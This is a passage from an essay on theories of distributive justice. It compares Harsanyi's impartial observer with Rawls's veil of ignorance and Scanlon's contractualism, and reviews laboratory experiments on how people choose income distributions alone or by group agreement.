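Scanlon offered such a reason. In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, published in 1982 in the collection that reprinted Harsanyi's essay, he argued that people want to be able to justify their conduct to others on grounds that the others could not reasonably reject. The eldest child may want the whole farm but also want to be able to justify the division to the other children. Not everyone has this desire, so Scanlon's answer would not persuade the people in Kliemt's hardest cases, but the desire is a more familiar motive than a wish to maximise the average.

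Scanlon used this idea to separate the question of whether a rule is acceptable to each person who has to live under it from the question of whether one self-interested person would choose it without knowing which position they will occupy. People confuse the two because both require us to consider every position. But a person choosing in ignorance can accept a small chance of a terrible position in exchange for a large chance of a slightly better one, and the people who end up in the terrible position may have good reason to object.

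Suppose a city could flood a valley to make a reservoir. Each of the 10,000 households in the city would gain 0.1 from cheaper water, and each of the 20 households in the valley would lose 40, even after compensation. The total gain is 1,000 and the total loss is 800, so a person with an equal chance of belonging to any of these households would favour the reservoir, for an expected gain of only about 0.02. To answer Scanlon's question, we compare the objections that different people could make. A household in the valley can object to a loss of 40. The strongest objection against keeping the valley is that a household in the city would miss a gain of 0.1. It therefore seems reasonable for the people in the valley to reject the reservoir.

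This does not commit Scanlon to maximin. He thought that the strength of an objection depends on how badly off a person would be, how much better the alternative would be for them and how much others would lose. In the earlier example, someone on $25,000 under B can object to it because they would get $5,000 more under C. But someone on $45,000 under B can object to C because it would cut their income by $10,000, to $35,000. It is not obvious that the poorer person's objection should win.

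Comparing objections one by one also has a disadvantage. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five others, each of the six has an equally strong objection to being left behind. A person with an equal chance of being any of them would send the boat to the five, while Scanlon needs a further argument to reach that answer. So his question differs from Harsanyi's, though it is not always the better one.

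Scanlon still thought it useful to imagine not knowing one's own position. People tend to notice how a rule benefits them more than how it burdens others, and the exercise can correct this. On his view, though, it helps us judge what everyone could accept rather than replacing that judgement with a calculation about one person's prospects.

These differences support Mongin's decision to separate the tradition of impartiality from that of the social contract. Buchanan's negotiators, for example, make a contract but do not have to be impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in several recent contract theories, too, people agree for their own reasons, which may be generous or selfish. Rawls's use of both impartiality and a contract is therefore not evidence that either requires the other.

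### What the likeness can prove

The likeness between Harsanyi's method and Rawls's supports only a limited inference by Yeager. Suppose two watches look alike and keep the same time, but one runs on a spring and the other on a battery. We can conclude that a watch does not need a battery, but not that the battery in the second watch does nothing, and it would be absurd to conclude that no watch runs on one.

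The conclusion that a watch does not need a battery corresponds to claim 1, that a person can state and defend an ignorance test without a contract. Harsanyi's example would support this claim even if Rawls had never written. The likeness between Harsanyi's test and Rawls's matters only because Yeager wanted to say something about Rawls's idea of impartiality in particular. It supports his conclusion only for the part the two tests share, that choosers should not know their own position. It does not extend to Rawls's refusal to use probabilities or his requirement of good faith, because Harsanyi's test includes neither.

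Yeager had his own doubts about the example. Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, reports that Yeager questioned whether a rational person always chooses the highest expected utility, but thought it made sense to imagine oneself in another person's position, with that person's values and tastes. Yeager could consistently keep Harsanyi's impartial observer and give her a more cautious decision rule, and she would still be choosing alone. But he could not then use Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes expected utility, to show that the result is utilitarian.

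Yeager's 1985 comparison did not include Vickrey, though it could have, since Vickrey's newcomer also chooses alone. Adding him would make claim 1 slightly more secure for anyone who dislikes Harsanyi's extended preferences. It would not help with the other claims, because more examples of the test without a contract would not show what the contract does in a theory that has one.

To support claim 2, that the agreement in Rawls's theory makes no difference, we have to remove the agreement and see whether anything changes. We cannot test this on Harsanyi's theory, because it never contained an agreement. Without the agreement, Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment is much weaker. Yeager defended claim 2 separately, arguing that Rawls relied on his own intuitions and disguised them as the decisions of imaginary people. Even if Yeager was right, one of those intuitions might be that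 just rules are rules each person could accept.

Claim 3, that no ignorance test draws its authority from agreement, goes furthest beyond the evidence. We could easily design one that does. Suppose the members of a new housing cooperative sign a contract to follow whatever rules they choose, and they choose the rules before drawing lots for the flats. They choose without knowing which flat they will get, and they are bound afterwards because they signed. Yeager might doubt that whole societies could ever do this, but the likeness between Harsanyi and Rawls gives us no reason to think it impossible.

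### Whether Harsanyi's test depends on consent

Claim 1 would lose its best example if Harsanyi had relied on consent without saying so. Some philosophers describe him as though he did. Weithman, for example, says the equal-chance assumption is about how "parties to a social contract" should reason. The language of gambling makes this reading natural. Someone who buys a lottery ticket normally accepts the risk of losing, so Harsanyi's observer seems to have accepted the risk of being poor on behalf of whoever turns out to be poor.

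Harsanyi takes people's preferences into account without requiring their consent. Heath mentions the biblical story of Naboth, who refused to sell his vineyard although King Ahab offered him a better one or a good price. For Buchanan, Naboth's refusal would settle the matter. Harsanyi's observer would ask how much Naboth loses if he has to sell, how much the king gains and what happens to everyone else under a rule that permits forced sales. She may well decide that such a rule makes owners too insecure. Even then, she would be counting Naboth's attachment to his land as one loss among others, and treating his refusal only as evidence of how strong that attachment is.

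Heath objected that Harsanyi's restriction to "true" preferences would allow some people to decide what is good for others, and asked whether officials could force an owner to sell if they thought the refusal irrational. Harsanyi described how to make moral judgements and did not give officials that power, so the objection may be unfair. But it shows how little his test depends on consent. If Naboth refused merely because he was angry with the king that day, Harsanyi's observer can discount the refusal, but a contract theorist who requires actual consent cannot.

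We can also describe Harsanyi's procedure without mentioning a gamble. A doctor could calculate the average benefit of each of two treatments across all her patients, weighting them equally, and choose the treatment with the higher average. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the patients would make the same calculation. But nobody has accepted a risk, and the doctor has not asked the patients what they would have agreed to.

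The test involves consent only if someone uses it to answer a person who has lost, such as Ben, who has to live without a library. An official might tell him that he would have taken the gamble if he had not known who he was. This appeals to a hypothetical agreement, and Ben can reply that he never made one. The official could instead say that the pool does more good on average and that Ben's interests counted as much as Anna's. Ben can't make the same objection to this answer because it doesn't rely on a contract, though he may not find it much more comforting.

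## What people choose behind a veil, alone and by agreement

Rawls's parties all reason alike, so having to agree can affect their choice only by limiting what they can honestly promise. Real people who don't know which income they will get still have different values, and some will take risks that others refuse. They might choose one rule when deciding alone and another when everyone in the room has to accept it. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how people choose under such conditions, usually with students and small sums of money.

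The ideal experiment would have some people choose alone behind a veil and similar people choose as a group behind the same veil. The best-known experiments come close because they recorded what each person preferred before the group met.

### Groups that had to agree

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would agree unanimously and would choose the difference principle. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested both predictions in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* and confirmed only the first. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) later collected 98 experiments from universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, where Polish colleagues repeated the original design.

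Each experiment had five students, who read about four principles for distributing income:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which the group sets.
- Make the average as high as possible after limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest, again by an amount the group sets.

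In the basic version, the students had to pass a test on the principles and then make four choices alone. After each choice they drew a slip from a bag to find out which of five income classes they were in, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. Then they discussed the principles as a group for about 25 minutes on average. They had to agree unanimously to end the discussion, and then agree on a principle by secret ballot. The experimenters used that principle to select a set of payoffs and assigned the five students to them at random. A group that failed to agree got a set of payoffs chosen without any principle.

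Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The seven failures were all in Warsaw, where the organisers had mistakenly called for a vote after five minutes and ended the experiment at the first deadlock. Another five groups decided by majority. Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 63 chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, ten chose the highest average, seven chose a limit on the gap and one chose the highest possible minimum.

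The guaranteed minimum was typically about $10,000 to $11,000 a year in North America, close to the poverty line at the time, and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. Many students wanted a minimum so that nobody would starve, but worried that a high one would discourage work. One hoped to be rich without having "the feeling that there are people hungry".

This result counts against the difference principle, but the students' favourite is close to the mixed view that Rawls found hardest to argue against.

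### Average income and average utility

Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that the groups supported Harsanyi no more than Rawls. That doesn't follow, because the principle they attributed to Harsanyi maximises average income, while his own theory maximises average utility. One of the problems they gave their students shows how much this matters. It had four possible distributions, in thousands of dollars a year. The averages assume that the five classes are equally large:

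| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 27 | 32 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 28 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 31 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 18.2 |

A group that maximises average income chooses distribution 1, and a group that maximises the lowest income chooses distribution 4. A group that maximises the average with a guaranteed minimum of $14,000 chooses distribution 3. Someone with logarithmic utility and an equal chance of being in any class also chooses distribution 3, because she values the four distributions as much as guaranteed incomes of $20,000, $19,400, $20,400 and $18,000 respectively. A student who votes for a minimum may therefore be choosing as a moderately cautious person should choose under Harsanyi's theory.

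Frohlich and Oppenheimer cite a similar argument, a model by the economists Roger Howe and John Roemer in which moderately cautious people settle on a guaranteed minimum. But caution doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, we would expect the most cautious groups to set the highest minimums, but the link between the two was weak. The students' general support for redistributing income predicted the minimums much better, accounting for 44 per cent of the variation between groups.

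The small payoffs also make it difficult to measure caution. The best and worst places in distribution 1 differ by $20,000 a year on paper, but by only $2 in the student's actual pay. In some groups, the experimenters tried to raise the stakes by widening the range of incomes or by giving each student a $40 credit and having the group decide how to distribute losses from it. Neither change significantly affected the minimum, though some of these comparisons involved only three or four groups per condition.

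### Whether having to agree changed the choice

The students ranked the four principles several times, so we can compare what they preferred just before the discussion with what they preferred after the group's decision. The numbers ranking each principle first were:

| | Before discussion | After decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average with a guaranteed minimum | 236 | 287 |
| Highest average | 105 | 77 |
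| Average with a limited gap | 39 | 28 |
| Highest minimum | 29 | 17 |

Before they had to agree on anything, 58 per cent of the students ranked the guaranteed minimum first. If people with these preferences were divided at random into groups of five, and each group took the principle that the most members ranked first, tossing a coin to break ties, about 76 per cent of the groups would choose the guaranteed minimum. In the actual experiments, 78 per cent did.

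This comparison is rough, since the real groups were not random samples and talked before they voted. But it suggests that the need for agreement did little to change which principle usually won, and mostly turned a common preference into a unanimous decision. In about three quarters of the groups that agreed unanimously, at least one member personally preferred a principle other than the one the group adopted.

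After the discussion, 93 students, nearly a quarter, changed their first choice, most of them to the guaranteed minimum. In ten other groups, the experimenters imposed a minimum of $9,900 without a discussion or a vote. The number of students in these groups who ranked the guaranteed minimum first was 25 out of 50 both before and after the announcement. Something about meeting as a group therefore made a difference, but we can't tell whether it was the discussion or the vote, because the groups with an imposed rule had neither. A group that talked for 25 minutes and then let each member choose separately would have helped distinguish the two effects.

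The groups negotiated mainly over the size of the minimum, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe as the outcome of bargaining among people with different views about need, desert and incentives. Rawls's parties could not have bargained like this, because his veil hides their values as well as their incomes. The students had a thinner veil and knew whether they approved of high taxes, so they had differences to settle by agreement.

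The thinner veil weakens the experiments as a test of Rawls's prediction, because participants could still reason from their own plans. One student said he planned to be earning a great deal of money when he was over fifty and didn't expect to settle for an average income. But the thinner veil also makes the experiments more informative about how reaching agreement affects people who still have opinions. The participants compromised on the level of a rule that most of them already favoured.

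### Agreement without a veil

Herne and Suojanen (2004), in *The role of information in choices over income distributions*, compared groups that chose an income distribution behind a veil with groups that chose without one. In the groups without a veil, members had equal bargaining power and each could veto a proposal. These groups were more likely to choose the distribution whose lowest income was highest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were what makes people favour the worst off. They also talked about justice more often.

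The veto probably explains much of this. Someone who knows that she will be the poorest member of the group has a strong reason to reject a distribution that leaves her with very little, so the others have to offer her something better or explain why she should accept it. Behind a veil, nobody knows that she will be the poorest, so each member can treat the lowest income as a risk worth taking, and the group doesn't have to justify the loss to someone who knows she will bear it.

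Scanlon drew the same contrast in theory, between people's objections to a rule and one chooser's chances under it. Herne and Suojanen's result suggests that real groups can also choose differently in the two situations, and that agreement may protect the poorest better when people know their own positions. This is some evidence against assuming that the veil and the contract lead to the same rules.

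It doesn't show that a veto always favours the poor, since the richest member has one too. If the members of a group get nothing unless they agree, everyone has about the same reason to give way, but if failure leaves existing incomes in place, the richest can wait, as the slaveholders could in Buchanan's theory. In a laboratory, the experimenter can make bargaining power equal by choosing what happens when the group fails to agree.

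### Living under the rule afterwards

Rawls thought that people should only agree to principles they could keep to once the veil lifted. Frohlich and Oppenheimer studied what happened after a principle was set in 28 groups of students. In 18 groups the students chose the principle, while in the other ten the experimenters imposed the minimum of $9,900. The students then spent three rounds correcting spelling mistakes in texts by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Each extra correction paid more, so five paid $2.50 and ten paid $13. After each round the experimenters taxed the higher earners to bring everyone up to the minimum.

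Support for the guaranteed minimum barely changed. Of the 105 students under that principle, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 did so at the end. Support did not fall significantly among either the students who paid the tax or those who received the money.

Choosing the rule still affected students' satisfaction and output. Before they started work, students who had taken part in the choice were more satisfied with the rule, averaging 3.94 against 3.33 for those who had it imposed on them. After three rounds the gap had shrunk to 3.90 against 3.60 and was no longer statistically significant. The least productive students improved considerably, and so needed less money from the others, when their group had chosen the rule but not when the experimenters had imposed it.

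Unanimity may have contributed to this. The students rated their confidence in their ranking of the principles from 1 to 5. In groups that had decided unanimously, average confidence rose from 3.84 to 4.26 over the three rounds. It stayed at 4.04 in groups that had decided by majority, and rose only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.67, where the rule was imposed. But there were only five majority groups, so the comparison between unanimity and majority is weak.

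These results give some support to the idea that agreement helps people live with a rule, but they are weaker evidence about Rawls's strains of commitment. The students could complain or work more slowly, but they couldn't refuse to pay the tax, and a guaranteed minimum is one of the easier principles to accept if things go badly. Rawls was worried about people who gamble on a high average and end up with a terrible life. Losing a few dollars is not much like that, and no experimenter could ethically put someone in that position.

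Frohlich and Oppenheimer went further and argued that the experiments give the guaranteed minimum a claim to ethical validity. They reasoned that a single philosopher can't imagine the range of values and experiences that a group brings to a discussion. That is a sensible reason for philosophers to consult other people. But it treats the group's agreement as evidence of what is just, and the experiments can't settle whether agreement also makes a rule just.

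If agreement gives a rule its authority, the ten groups that chose the highest average chose the right rule for their fifty or so students, and the groups that chose a guaranteed minimum chose the right rule for theirs. If agreement is only evidence that a rule is right, the larger number of groups that chose a minimum gives us some reason to think that the ten were mistaken. Every ballot the students cast is compatible with both views. So is the extra satisfaction of the students who chose their own rule, because people can be pleased with a bad decision that they made themselves.

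### One chooser, with or without a stake

In one of the ten groups, a student said that he was judging society "as if I'm some kind of god", by what was best for everyone rather than for himself, and so he wanted the highest average. He admitted that if he imagined landing in one of the positions himself, he would put a limit on the gap between rich and poor first. The group chose the highest average, though another member remarked, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom."

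Harsanyi would not have expected the student to change his answer. He thought the same reasoning applied whether the judge might end up in the society or was an impartial outsider with nothing to gain. Several studies have tested this with people who chose alone, so agreement can't explain any difference between the two roles.

Traub, Seidl and colleagues (2003), in *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding*, asked people to evaluate income distributions in two roles: as recipients, who imagined receiving an income from the distribution they liked best, and as umpires, who would receive nothing. They also varied whether people knew the probabilities of the different incomes. When people did not know the probabilities, they were on average less averse to inequality as umpires than as recipients. About half became less averse when they moved to the umpire's role, but about a quarter became more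 averse.

Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2006), in *To be or not to be involved*, used a questionnaire to compare two readings of Harsanyi, one in which the judge is involved in the society and one in which the judge is detached from it. The answers differed systematically between the two, whatever the respondents' cultural background. In a later version, respondents were more willing to accept a policy that moved income from the poor to the rich when they judged it from outside. Both teams found that having something at stake made people more egalitarian.

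A third experiment points the other way. In *Whose impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) had 192 students at a German university divide money among three people who had started with unequal amounts. In the most unequal round, the three had 0, 20 and 100 units, and each student decided how to divide another 180. Giving them 100, 80 and 0 respectively would leave each with 100. The units were worth ten cents each, and students earned about €15 on average.

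Some of the students were among the three recipients but did not know which one they were. Others, whom Aguiar and colleagues call ideal observers, received a fixed payment regardless of the division. The observers equalised the final amounts in 68 per cent of their decisions, compared with 57 per cent for the students behind the veil.

Attitudes to risk seem to explain part of the difference. Students behind the veil who said they were willing to take risks chose more unequal divisions, in effect betting that they were the person who had started with 100. The observers weren't gambling, and their attitudes to risk had no significant effect on their choices. Scores on a test of cooperativeness did not predict students' decisions in either role. The students only rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, so this measure probably misses a good deal about their attitudes to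 risk.

These studies may conflict because they differ in whether greater equality lowers the average payoff. In the German experiment the total was fixed, so equality did not lower the average. An outsider had no reason to leave one person with more than another, while someone behind the veil might enjoy a gamble. When greater equality does lower the average, an outsider might accept more inequality to raise it, and someone who could end up poor might prefer to play safe. Testing this would require an experiment that compares the two roles both when equality lowers the average and when it does not.

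Aguiar and colleagues also gave some students a third role, meant to resemble Adam Smith's sympathetic spectator. These students received a fixed payment for their decision, like the observers, but they also started with a low, medium or high amount, as the recipients had. They equalised the final amounts in only 54 per cent of decisions. Otherwise, they tended to favour the recipient who had started with the same amount as they had. For example, recipients with the lowest starting amount got about 20 units more from a spectator who had also started there than from an ideal observer.

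People in this role could not gain money by favouring one recipient over another, but they still favoured those who shared their starting position. This suggests that Harsanyi's observer, who is meant to be sympathetic as well as impartial, may find it hard to be both. Hayek made a similar mistake when he assumed that his children would join a white American family.

All these experiments compare people who chose alone, and the differences between their choices are at least as large as any that the need for agreement seems to have caused in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups. A contract theorist should not attribute a difference between Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's parties to the contract, since giving the observer a personal stake could also produce one.

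### Ordinary choices and choices behind the veil

Behind a veil, inequality in a society becomes a risk to the person choosing. *Biases in choices about fairness* gives the example of a society in which 2 per cent of people live in poverty. Someone about to take a random place in it has a 2 per cent chance of living in poverty. Support for redistribution may then be little more than a wish for insurance.

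The experiment in *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* supports this suspicion. As participants became more certain of their incomes, their preferences about redistribution became more extreme, and most of them valued redistribution as protection against bad luck rather than for equity. A smaller group proposed levels of redistribution that went against their own financial interests, though most of them had little to lose by it.

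In *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame (2008) proved that, under certain assumptions, a person's choices behind the veil follow entirely from two kinds of ordinary choice: how she gambles with her own money, and how she weighs her own income against other people's when nothing is uncertain.

The proof replaces each possible outcome with a "selfish equivalent", the sum that the chooser would find exactly as good as that outcome if she received it and everybody else got nothing. A distribution behind the veil then becomes a gamble over sums of her own money, and we already know how she ranks those.

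Suppose that two people will live under either even rules, which give each of them $45,000, or uneven rules, which give one $90,000 and the other $10,000. Compare a selfish chooser, who cares only about her own income, with a generous one, who values each dollar the other person gets as much as half a dollar of her own. In thousands of dollars, their selfish equivalents are:

| | She has 90, the other 10 | She has 10, the other 90 | Both have 45 |
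|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish chooser | 90 | 10 | 45 |
| Generous chooser | 95 | 55 | 67.5 |

Suppose also that both choosers are equally cautious, each valuing money for herself by its square root. Behind the veil, the uneven rules give the selfish chooser an equal chance of 90 or 10, which she values as much as a certain 40, so she prefers the even rules, which give her 45. The uneven rules give the generous chooser an equal chance of 95 or 55, worth about 73.6 to her, so she prefers them to the even rules, which are worth 67.5. The selfish chooser picks equality because she is afraid of being poor. The generous chooser minds being poor less because somebody else would then be rich. We therefore can't read a person's concern for others directly from how much equality she chooses behind a veil.

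The theorem assumes three things about the chooser's preferences. She thinks no outcome is worse than everyone having nothing. For every distribution, there is some sum she would like at least as much if she alone received it. And if two lotteries have the same chances, and she likes each outcome of the first at least as much as the matching outcome of the second, then she likes the first lottery at least as much as the second.

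The second assumption fails for some very generous people. A mother might prefer any arrangement in which her child eats to any in which the child has nothing, however much money she would get herself. We can't learn what risks she would take with the child's meals by watching her gamble with her own money. The first assumption fails for someone so spiteful that she would rather everyone had nothing than have $10,000 herself while a neighbour had $90,000.

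The third assumption excludes some reasonable moral views. Under it, someone who thinks it equally good for Anna or Ben to get the music scholarship must be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving it to Anna, so they can't prefer the toss for giving both a fair chance. They also can't follow Buchak's advice to be more careful with an acquaintance's shoulder than with their own, because the theorem requires them to treat other people's risks as they treat their own.

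Kariv and Zame concluded that preferences behind the veil have no special moral standing. If attitudes to risk and to other people are matters of taste, and together they determine what a person who meets the assumptions chooses behind the veil, then that choice is also a matter of taste. This is a serious problem for any theory that treats the choice itself as the source of justice. Harsanyi could answer that people's tastes include mistakes and prejudices, which a moral judge should correct before choosing. But such a correction needs a reason from outside the choice, and so does the claim that a judge should be more or less cautious than she is.

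The theorem also covers less of Harsanyi's theory than Kariv and Zame suggest. Their chooser might get anyone's income, but she values it by her own preferences, as Vickrey's newcomer does. From 1955 onwards, Harsanyi's observer also had to take on the other person's tastes. People often gamble with their own money and give some of it away, but nobody has to choose between being the pilot on $70,000 and the walker on $30,000.
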